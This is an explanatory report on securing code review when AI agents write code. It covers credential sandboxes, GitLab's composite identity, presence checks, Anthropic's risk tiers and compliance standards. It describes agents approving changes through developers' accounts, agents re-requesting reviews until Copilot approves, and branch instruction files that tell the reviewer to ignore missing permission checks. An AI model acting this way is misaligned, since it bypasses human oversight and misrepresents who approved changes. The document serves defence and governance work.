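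Somebody still has to administer the repository, and in a team of two that person probably also writes code. Ana could keep a second account for administration and never sign in to it on the machine where her agent runs. But if that account could approve changes proposed by her first, she could get around the rule against self-review. Leaving the administration account out of the code-owners file prevents its approval from satisfying the review requirement.

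### Sandboxes and proxies

A narrow token helps only if the agent can't find a broader one. A sandbox has to hide the tokens stored by Git and "gh", any unlocked SSH key and the signed-in browser, so that the agent has only the credential the team gave it. It can then no longer approve its own work as the developer.

With a proxy, the agent does not hold a GitHub credential at all. It sends its push to the proxy, a program outside the sandbox, which checks the repository and branch, adds the GitHub token and forwards the push. The proxy rejects pushes to any other branch. Anthropic has described this design for Claude Code on the web, which runs on Anthropic's servers.

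In principle, a proxy can also inspect each request and let the agent open pull requests but not submit reviews. GitHub's tokens can't be limited this way. A company would have to build this and keep it working as GitHub's API changed. It would also have to block every other route from the sandbox to GitHub, or the agent could bypass the proxy.

Companies have begun to sell products that limit local agents. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes AgentPass, a gateway from the security company Hypr that keeps the credentials for a company's tools and gives agents short-lived tokens for particular tools. It can find Claude Code, Codex and Cursor on developers' machines, and it asks a person to confirm sensitive operations with a passkey. Hypr says that AgentPass can redirect and block agents' traffic on macOS but mainly reports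 what agents do on Windows 11. These are the vendor's claims, and the article does not describe a customer using the product for code review.

### Approval of the latest push

The latest-push rule, which requires approval from someone other than the last pusher, is already available and can be turned on with one setting. It helps in fewer cases than its name suggests. Suppose Ana's agent uses her account to update Ben's branch from main and then to approve his pull request. Because her account made the last push, her approval may no longer be enough.

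At Bashi AI, 71 merges rested on approvals submitted by agents. For some of them, the lead's account had also made the last push, which was a branch update. The rule against approval by the account that pushed last was off, so it is unclear whether it would have rejected those approvals. Even if it would have, an agent could get around it by approving without pushing first.

A bot identity can weaken the rule. If Ana's agent uses an app's identity rather than her token to rewrite part of Ben's pull request, the rule no longer excludes her. It also doesn't exclude Ben when he asks Copilot to change Ana's pull request.

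### GitLab's composite identity

In January 2025, GitLab introduced a token with a "composite identity", which names both the agent and the person who started it. The agent can use a resource only if both it and that person have access (GitLab, 2025).

The agent works through a service account, GitLab's term for a bot account. When Ana starts an agent, GitLab issues a token that belongs to the service account but also contains her user number. GitLab checks both identities on each request. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, the more restrictive of the two roles applies. If Ana is a Maintainer and the service account is a Developer, the agent works as a Developer, so it normally can't change the project's approval settings.

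The agent's commits name the service account as their author. But when the agent opens a merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request), GitLab lists Ana as the request's author. By default, authors cannot approve their own merge requests, so Ben has to approve this one. GitLab's developer page *Composite Identity* explains that if the service account were the author, Ana could approve the change herself. GitLab argues that, for compliance purposes, prompting an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing it.

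GitLab's arrangement therefore keeps the advantage of using Ana's account without losing the agent's name. In recent versions, the audit log names the service account "on behalf of" Ana. This is delegation in the OAuth standard's terms, since the record shows both parties.

GitLab seems to have reached this position gradually. Its early 2025 documentation for an integration with Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, listed the service account as the primary author (GitLab). Later that year, GitLab's *Activity feed incorrectly attributes MR updates to human user* still described the service account as the correct creator of new merge requests. With the service account as author, a developer could presumably have approved a change she had requested.

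Composite identity can also handle the case where Ben asks an agent to rewrite part of Ana's merge request. The service account is again the author of the new commits, but GitLab records Ben as the committer, a second name that Git stores with each commit. If the project turns on an optional setting that bars committers from approving, Ben's approval does not count. Miami University's *Best Practice* requires this setting for the university's IT projects to meet an ISO request for separation of duties, though the policy does not concern agents.

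An exception applies when GitLab signs a commit made through its website or API. GitLab may replace the committer with its own identity, in which case it compares approvers with the commit's author instead. If the author is the service account, Ben's approval might still count. A team that relies on this setting should test it with a real agent.

Other exceptions matter more for local agents. Composite identity covers agents that run on GitLab's runners, the machines that carry out a project's automated jobs, but not GitLab's own chat agent in a developer's editor. If Claude Code on Ana's machine uses her GitLab token, GitLab records the agent's actions as Ana's, as GitHub would.

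GitLab's instructions for developers explain how to issue a composite token to another company's software, so a company could perhaps give one to a local agent. The company would need a Premium or Ultimate licence and some programming, because two required settings are not available on GitLab's website. It would also have to keep Ana's own token out of the agent's reach. There seems to be no published account of a team doing this.

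Scheduled automations run without a linked person, so the service account is both author and committer. Ana could presumably approve work from an automation she set up, which GitHub does not allow with Copilot's automations. Administrators can also undo the protection. GitLab's *Exceptions and bypass in MR approval policies* describes a design that lets chosen service accounts and tokens bypass approval policies, mainly for automated updates. A team that exempted its agent's service account this way would lose the second approval.

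### Proof that a person is present

A team can also leave Ana's session on the machine but require new evidence that a person is present at the time of approval. GitLab can require approvers to authenticate again before they approve. If Ana must enter her password, an agent that holds only her token cannot finish the approval. But the password doesn't prove that a person entered it, because an agent might be able to read it from a file or fill it in from a password manager.

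A hardware key that needs a touch is harder for software to operate. Gervais explains in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask* that under WebAuthn, the web standard for signing in with such keys, the touch is a test of "user presence", which shows only that someone interacted with the device. "User verification", by PIN, password or biometric recognition, gives more evidence of who that person was, but neither test shows what the person understood or agreed to.

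Suppose Ana's key flashes while she is working and she touches it, thinking that Git needs it for her own push. If the request came from her agent's approval of Ben's change, she has physically confirmed the approval without deciding to give it. Gervais, who runs a technology company, points to European rules for online card and bank payments as a better model. Under those rules, the payer must see the amount and the recipient, and the authentication code works only for that amount and recipient.

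A code review could work the same way. Ben's device would show the repository, the pull request and the exact commit, and he would touch the device to sign all three. GitHub already ties each approval to a commit, so the new part would be a signature that an agent could not produce from a stored token.

GitHub already requires a signed-in user to authenticate again before certain actions that could give a new person or system access to the account. GitHub's *Sudo mode* gives examples such as adding an SSH key or creating a personal access token, but does not include approving a pull request. The requirement can stop an agent from using Ana's browser session to create a broader token for itself. However, according to *Sudo モード*, the Japanese edition of the page, the session stays in sudo mode for a time after she authenticates, so an agent sharing it could perform other sensitive actions without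 asking her.

GitHub has since extended this into "proof of presence", which lets companies on its Enterprise Cloud plan require a new sign-in or a multi-factor challenge before high-impact actions. Before relying on the feature for code review, a company should check whether it can cover pull request approvals.

Frequent checks may also lose their value. If the engineers at Bashi AI had needed to touch a key each time a branch update required a new approval, they would probably soon have been doing it out of habit. A team could reduce this risk by updating branches less often, or by requiring the touch only for changes to sensitive files.

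### A setup for Ana and Ben

The table shows how each remedy affects the four cases when a team uses it alone.

| Remedy | Ana approves a change she requested from a bot | Ben's agent writes and Ana's agent approves | One session writes as a bot and approves as Ana | An agent suspends the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot identity, with Ana's token still available | Still possible | Still possible | Still possible | Still possible |
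| Code owners who are all people | Still possible | Still possible with Ana's token | Still possible with Ana's token | Still possible |
| Sandbox or proxy that withholds developer credentials | Still possible | Prevented, unless the agent's own account can approve | Prevented | Prevented, unless the agent's own account has administrator permission |
| No administrator permission | Still possible | Still possible | Still possible | Prevented |
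| Latest-push rule | Still possible | Prevented only if Ana's account pushed last | Still possible | Still possible |
| Composite identity | Prevented when a person starts the agent | Still possible with Ana's token | Prevented, unless the agent also has another person's token | Normally prevented |
| New authentication for each approval | Still possible | Needs Ana's participation | Needs Ana's participation | Prevented only if the check also covers settings |

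On GitHub, Ana and Ben can combine several of these remedies. Each developer's agent gets its own GitHub App, installed on one repository. The apps can change the repository's code but only read its issues and pull requests. A small service running elsewhere holds the apps' private keys and gives the agents the one-hour tokens, since an agent with a private key could create new tokens for itself.

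The agents run in sandboxes that contain none of Ana's or Ben's credentials. A ruleset limits Ana's app to branches beginning "agent-ana/" and Ben's to "agent-ben/". On main, a second ruleset requires one approval from a code owner, and Ana and Ben are the only code owners. It also dismisses stale approvals, applies the latest-push rule and has an empty bypass list. Neither developer's everyday account has administrator permission.

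Ana asks her agent to fix a bug. It pushes the fix to "agent-ana/fix-login" under the app's name. She reads the diff in her browser and opens the pull request herself, so GitHub lists her as the pull request's author and does not count her approval of it. This has much the same effect as GitLab's composite identity, because the record shows both the app that pushed the code and the person who asked for it.

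Ben reads the change and asks for a clearer error message. His agent cannot push to Ana's branch, so Ana passes the request to her own agent. After the new push, GitHub dismisses any earlier approval and Ben reviews the result. If the branch needs an update from main, Ana should make it. If Ben's account made the last push, the latest-push rule could leave nobody able to approve the change.

This setup handles all four cases if the developers follow it. The main daily inconvenience is that Ana has to open each pull request by hand. The agent also cannot reply to review comments or open a draft while she is away. A proxy that let the agent open pull requests but not review them would remove some of this work, but the app would then be the author, so Ana could approve the change she requested.

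Ana's app still lacks some of Copilot's limits. GitHub does not automatically hold workflows for a person's approval when the app pushes code, so a workflow that runs on every push could expose its secrets to code nobody has read. The team should keep deployment passwords out of workflows that run on agent branches. GitHub also does not require the app's commits to link to a session log, so Ben can see how the agent reached its result only if Ana saves and shares the transcript.

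The larger gap is on Ben's machine. His "gh" client may be signed in outside the sandbox, where he can start another agent in an ordinary terminal and tell it to handle his reviews. That agent can approve Ana's pull request as Ben, and the approval satisfies every rule in this setup. His employer could forbid this or manage his laptop more strictly, but the repository's rules can't detect that an agent gave the approval. If Ben had to touch his hardware key for every approval, the agent could not complete one without him, though he could still touch the key without reading the change.

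## Whether the second approver must be a person

Some companies require a person's approval less often, instead of trying to prove that a person approved every change. On this third view, software should approve routine changes under its own name, and people should decide only on changes that could do serious harm.

### The case for rationing attention

Reviewers are short of time. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that code output per Anthropic engineer had grown by 200 percent in a year, and that many of its customers' pull requests got "skims rather than deep reads". Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) reported that in a survey of 200 security and technology leaders by the security company ArmorCode, 40 percent named the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge.

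Anthropic's Claude Code team made the most detailed argument for change in a post of 15 October 2026, which the Japanese technology site @IT summarised. Anthropic's main shared repository took in about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. At ten minutes per change, reviewing September's daily volume would fill the working day of 625 people.

The argument is easier to examine as an inequality. Let *f* be the probability that a change still contains a serious fault after the automated checks, *d* the chance that a human reviewer would catch it, *L* the loss it would cause and *c* the cost of the reviewer's time. A human review is worth having when:

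*f* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer's time costs $10 per change and that reviewers catch half of all serious faults. A correction to the documentation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that would cost $1,000, so the review saves 5 cents on average. A change to the payment code has a 1 in 100 chance of a fault that would cost $100,000, so the review saves $500 on average. Requiring Ben's approval for both wastes his time on the first and may leave him too little for the second. If he has an hour for 30 pull requests, he can give each one two minutes. If software approves 27 of them, he has 20 minutes for each of the other three.

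The inequality has no term for the account that submits a change. A change is equally risky whether Ana types it herself, Copilot writes it, or an agent submits it with her token. Supporters of this view can therefore argue that the dispute over hosted and local agents focuses on the account when it should focus on the risk of the change.

Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team, as Anthropic acknowledges. Nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete picture of the product any more. Engineers who want to understand part of it ask Claude to explain it, which takes a few minutes. This works for questions they know to ask, but reviewing code also teaches them about changes they would not have thought to ask about.

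### Copilot's approvals

Copilot code review normally leaves a comment, which does not count towards the required approvals. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let it submit approvals that count. Every review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment alone does not affect the merge.

Copilot's approvals are off by default. An enterprise can keep them off everywhere or leave the decision to its organisations, and a repository's administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. Ana's team could let Copilot approve documentation and have people approve the login code. If somebody pushes a new commit after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, and the team can request another review.

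According to GitHub, Copilot does not review dependency files such as package.json, which list the outside packages a project uses. An attacker who can add a malicious package to that list doesn't need to change any other code, so a team should require a person to approve changes to these files.

GitHub advises teams to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review. In May 2026 it published a guide that recommended automated review as a filter before human review, not a replacement for it, according to @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026). The guide's main reason was that coding agents have no information about a system's past incidents or about operating constraints recorded outside the repository. Less than four months later, GitHub gave administrators the option of replacing human review with Copilot's.

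### Anthropic's risk tiers and Claude Ship

The Claude Code team decides how many people must approve a change after software has examined it. Claude runs the tests, and another agent reviews the diff without having seen the session that produced it. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs while others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review covers security. Any unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

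A classifier, here a program that sorts changes by risk, then assigns one of three tiers.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a switch that can turn them off | None, if the automated reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
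| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two approvals | Two |

A second classifier can send a change to a person for approval even when the tier does not require it, and changes to some paths always need a person's approval. After approval, the team runs the checks again against the latest main branch. Anthropic staff usually try new behaviour before customers receive it.

The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who may be the author. It is deliberately giving up review by a second person for those changes.

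Anthropic has moved its products in the same direction. An April 2026 version of its documentation said that findings from its Code Review product "don't approve or block your PR". In November it launched a beta of Claude Ship, which adds an agent called Claude Approvals. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* explains that a team writes an approval policy in a file in its repository. The policy can let Claude approve routine changes and require a person to approve others, based on Code Review's findings or on classifiers the team describes in ordinary language.

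Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode. Ana and Ben could keep reviewing everything for a month and compare their decisions with Claude's before they let its approval count.

Claude Ship also has a "/ship" command for developers who run Claude Code. Claude pushes the change, opens a pull request, reviews it and addresses the feedback. The developer's permissions and the branch rules determine whether Claude may merge the change. If the team's policy also lets Claude approve it, one company's software can take the change from Ana's machine to the main branch, and Ana may be the only person who knows about it.

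### When Copilot reviews Copilot's work

GitHub's documentation suggests, but does not say directly, that Copilot's approval counts on a pull request that Copilot wrote. It says that a Copilot approval satisfies the requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would" and lists no exception for Copilot's own work. In August 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced that automatic reviews of the cloud agent's pull requests would no longer be limited, so Copilot does review pull requests written by its own agent.

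The self-review rule probably does not prevent this either, because GitHub compares accounts, and the reviewer's account appears to be separate from the one that opens the cloud agent's pull requests. According to GitHub, developers who request a review through the API ask for "copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot]".

On that reading, Ana can ask Copilot for a change, request Copilot's review, and merge once Copilot approves. Ana's own approval still doesn't count under the requester rule, but she doesn't need it. GitHub tells requesters that "Another reviewer must approve the pull request", but does not say that the reviewer must be a person.

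Turning on Copilot's approvals could therefore remove the main protection GitHub built for its hosted agent. The path limits would still apply, but they depend on which files changed, not on who wrote the change. Before turning the feature on, a team should test it on a harmless pull request by Copilot. Requiring approval from code owners who are all people would keep a human reviewer whatever the test shows.

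Cursor treats it as normal for its own agents to write a change, check it and decide whether to approve it. In *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, Reid_Greer complained that Cursor's Approval Agent had rated a pull request by Cursor's cloud agent as low risk but refused to approve it. Bugbot, Cursor's automated reviewer, had passed the change without leaving the comment that the Approval Agent expected. Cursor's staff changed the behaviour and asked whether clean pull requests from the cloud agent were now approved automatically.

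### More merges and fewer reverts

Anthropic says its own results support the tiers. Between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40 percent. If automated approval were letting many bad changes through, that share would probably have risen.

But this compares one team before and after a period in which Anthropic also released new models, improved its automated reviews and invested in ways to undo mistakes quickly. Any of these changes could have reduced reverts, and there was no comparison group that kept the old approval rules.

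The mix of changes may also have shifted. In an invented example, a team merges 200 low-risk pull requests and 800 ordinary ones in June. It reverts 1 percent of the low-risk ones and 6 percent of the ordinary ones, for a total of 50 reverts, or 5 percent of all merges. In September it merges 1,200 low-risk pull requests and 800 ordinary ones, and the revert rate in each group stays the same. The total is now 60 reverts, or 3 percent of all merges. The overall revert rate has fallen by 40 percent, although neither kind of change has become safer and the number of reverts has risen.

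The Claude Code team can switch off a faulty feature without reverting its code, so wider use of such switches would lower the reverted share even if just as many features failed. The reverted share also leaves out security holes that nobody has found.

Anthropic also tracks incidents and how long pull requests wait for people. It says that if reverts and incidents rise, the team has only moved the human work somewhere else. It does not yet have a way to automatically tighten the approval rules when that happens, and its engineers want one before they allow more merges without human involvement.

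A fairer test would randomly assign low-risk changes to a human reviewer or to software, then compare the faults found later. A small team could instead have people check a random sample of the changes that software approved. If they read 300 and find no serious fault, the team can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such changes contain a serious fault the reviewers would recognise. The estimate applies only to the kinds of change in the sample.

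### Shared blind spots

Critics object that a second model may add little to the review. If the agent that wrote a change misunderstood how refunds work, a reviewer built on the same model may make the same mistake. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40 percent of serious bugs. If their misses are independent, together they will miss only 16 percent, but if they always miss the same bugs, the second reviewer adds nothing and they will still miss 40 percent.

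GitHub tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on ReviewBench, its benchmark of 219 proposed changes to open source projects. With a budget of $3 per review, the two models together caught 66.2 percent of critical bugs, while the best setup with one model caught 61.3 percent, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). Combining models from different companies helped a little, but the pair still missed about a third of the critical bugs.

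These figures don't show how much the bugs missed by the two models overlap, because the models shared one budget. If their misses were independent, each model would have needed to catch only about 42 percent of the bugs on its own for the pair to catch 66.2 percent. The result could therefore come from two strong reviewers that mostly miss the same bugs or from two weaker ones that miss different bugs. The comparison also doesn't test the main point of the objection, that a model is worse at finding faults in code it wrote itself.

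Defenders reply that Ana and Ben share blind spots too. They work on the same product, read the same documents and may have agreed on a mistaken design. A company can also choose AI reviewers that differ from one another more than its engineers do. GitHub announced in November that Copilot's default level of review now uses three models, plus another to combine their findings (*Copilot code review*, 2026).

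Some of a model's misses are random, and further reviews can catch those. One of Anthropic's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review and correction in one night. About 59 percent of the code that the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so the reviewer was finding old bugs a few at a time. Several reviews in parallel might have found them sooner, but they would not have found a bug that the model misses every time.

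If Copilot's approvals count, random misses make a faulty change more likely to pass the more often Copilot reviews it. Suppose Copilot has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a particular faulty change in each review, and the reviews are independent. After five reviews, the chance of at least one approval is 41 percent. An agent told to get a pull request merged might keep asking until Copilot approves it. A team can look for this by counting how many reviews a change received before it passed.

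It is also unclear whether people would do better. GitHub estimates that Copilot's most thorough level of review catches 67 percent of issues, but reports no comparable figure for human reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) claims that automated checks caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's tests of Claude Code. Those checks covered single commands during a session, which are easier to judge than a finished change.

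A New Relic study, which Help Net Security also reports, found that AI-generated code introduced nearly twice as many critical problems in running software as peer-reviewed code written by engineers. The two groups differed in who wrote the code as well as in whether a colleague reviewed it, so although the result seems to favour human review, the study can't show how much of the gap a human reviewer would have closed.

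The objection is strongest when the reviewer needs information that isn't in the code. Ben may remember that a similar change broke a customer's system last year. A team can give the reviewing agent its incident reports, but only if somebody wrote them. This is a reason to send some changes to people, but it doesn't show that every change needs a human approver.

### Who decides that a change is routine

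The inequality assumes that faults are accidental. An attacker can choose a change that looks routine, so its low apparent risk may be deliberate. An agent that has learned which descriptions get pull requests approved quickly can also make a change look low-risk, without any malice.

When Copilot reviews a pull request, it reads the repository's custom instructions from the branch under review instead of from main. GitHub presents this as a convenience, because developers can test new instructions before merging them. It also means that Ana's agent could add a line telling the reviewer to ignore missing permission checks, and Copilot would read that line while reviewing the same pull request. Copilot might not obey it, but a team that counts Copilot's approvals should require a person to approve any change to the instruction files.

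Claude Approvals becomes active only when the policy file is on the repository's default branch. If it also reads the policy from that branch, a pull request cannot loosen the policy that applies to it. The pull request could still loosen the policy for later pull requests, so the policy file belongs in the highest tier.

A fixed list of paths is harder to manipulate than a classifier. Someone in Reid_Greer's thread recommended a simple script that warns about changes to sensitive folders, such as those for database migrations. They wrote that matching paths is crude but "will never skip a migration because it decided the change was minor". However, a path list can miss a harmless-looking file that affects sensitive code elsewhere. Anthropic uses both methods, which seems right, because the list guarantees a minimum of human review and the classifier can add reviews that the list would miss.

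### SOC 2, PCI DSS and SLSA

A team may also have promised somebody else that a person reviews its changes. Three common standards differ on whether software could do that review instead.

SOC 2 is the most flexible. Under CC8.1, its criterion on changes, a company should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. Manji points out that the criterion does not require review by two people, so another company could choose a different control from Bashi AI's. It could tell its auditor that Copilot approves documentation changes after the tests pass and that people approve everything else.

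The company would then have to follow that description. If its written policy still requires approval by another engineer, a Copilot approval breaks the policy even though GitHub accepts it. An auditor could also ask who authorised the change. The company's best answer is probably that people approved a class of changes when they adopted the policy, though an auditor might not accept this if a classifier decides which changes belong to that class.

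Anthropic needs a similar argument to say that people make the final decision. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's engineers own "final approval", although Claude writes about 80 percent of the merged code. The Claude Code team's low-risk changes fit that description only if setting the policy counts as approving the changes it allows.

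PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, is stricter about approval than about review. Version 4.0.1 requires organisations to review their own software for vulnerabilities before release, but the review may be manual, automated or both. If it is manual, the reviewer must understand secure coding and must not be the code's author, and management must approve the change before release. Separately, authorised parties must approve changes to production, and the approval must be documented.

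An automated review can therefore meet the review requirement, but it doesn't by itself provide the authorised approval. If Copilot writes the code at Ana's request, the wording on manual review also lets her argue that she is not its author and may review it herself. A careful organisation would treat her as the author, as GitLab does.

SLSA is the strictest, because its two-party level requires two people to agree to each change to a protected branch. A Copilot approval cannot replace either person's, no matter how small the change is or how good the model is. A team that lets software approve documentation changes could still aim for a lower SLSA level, but could not claim two-party review for those changes.

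This strictness means that two people must spend time on even a corrected comma. It also has a benefit that the inequality leaves out, which is that anyone who receives the software can know, without trusting the producer's classifier, that no insider could have changed it alone. That assurance may justify many dull reviews for a widely used library, but a startup's internal dashboard probably doesn't need it.

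### Approvals in Copilot's name and in Ben's

GitHub shows when Copilot has approved a pull request. Since November 2026, its API has also returned fields that explicitly identify Copilot's reviews. Ana's team can count these approvals, check a sample of them and stop using them if too many prove wrong. An auditor can exclude them when counting changes that a person approved.

If Ben's local agent approves a change using Ben's credentials, its review may be as good as a hosted agent's, and the two might even use the same model. But the team can't tell the agent's approvals from Ben's own, so it can't measure how well the agent performs or find its approvals after a mistake. Bashi AI's 71 agent-submitted approvals were made with developers' credentials.

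A company can accurately describe a disclosed automated approval to a SOC 2 auditor and defend it. If it presents an approval that Ben's agent decided on as Ben's own review, it gives the auditor false evidence, even where the standard would have allowed software to approve the change openly. The same approval would also appear to satisfy SLSA's requirement for a second person, even though no second person made the decision.

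The risk tiers also depend on this distinction. Suppose Ana's team copies Anthropic's scheme and requires two people for changes to its payment code. If agents can approve as Ben and as a third colleague, a high-risk change can reach main with no more human judgement than a typo fix. Supporters of the tiers argue that a change's risk matters more than which account wrote it. They may be right, but the tiers protect the riskiest code only if agents cannot approve changes through people's accounts.
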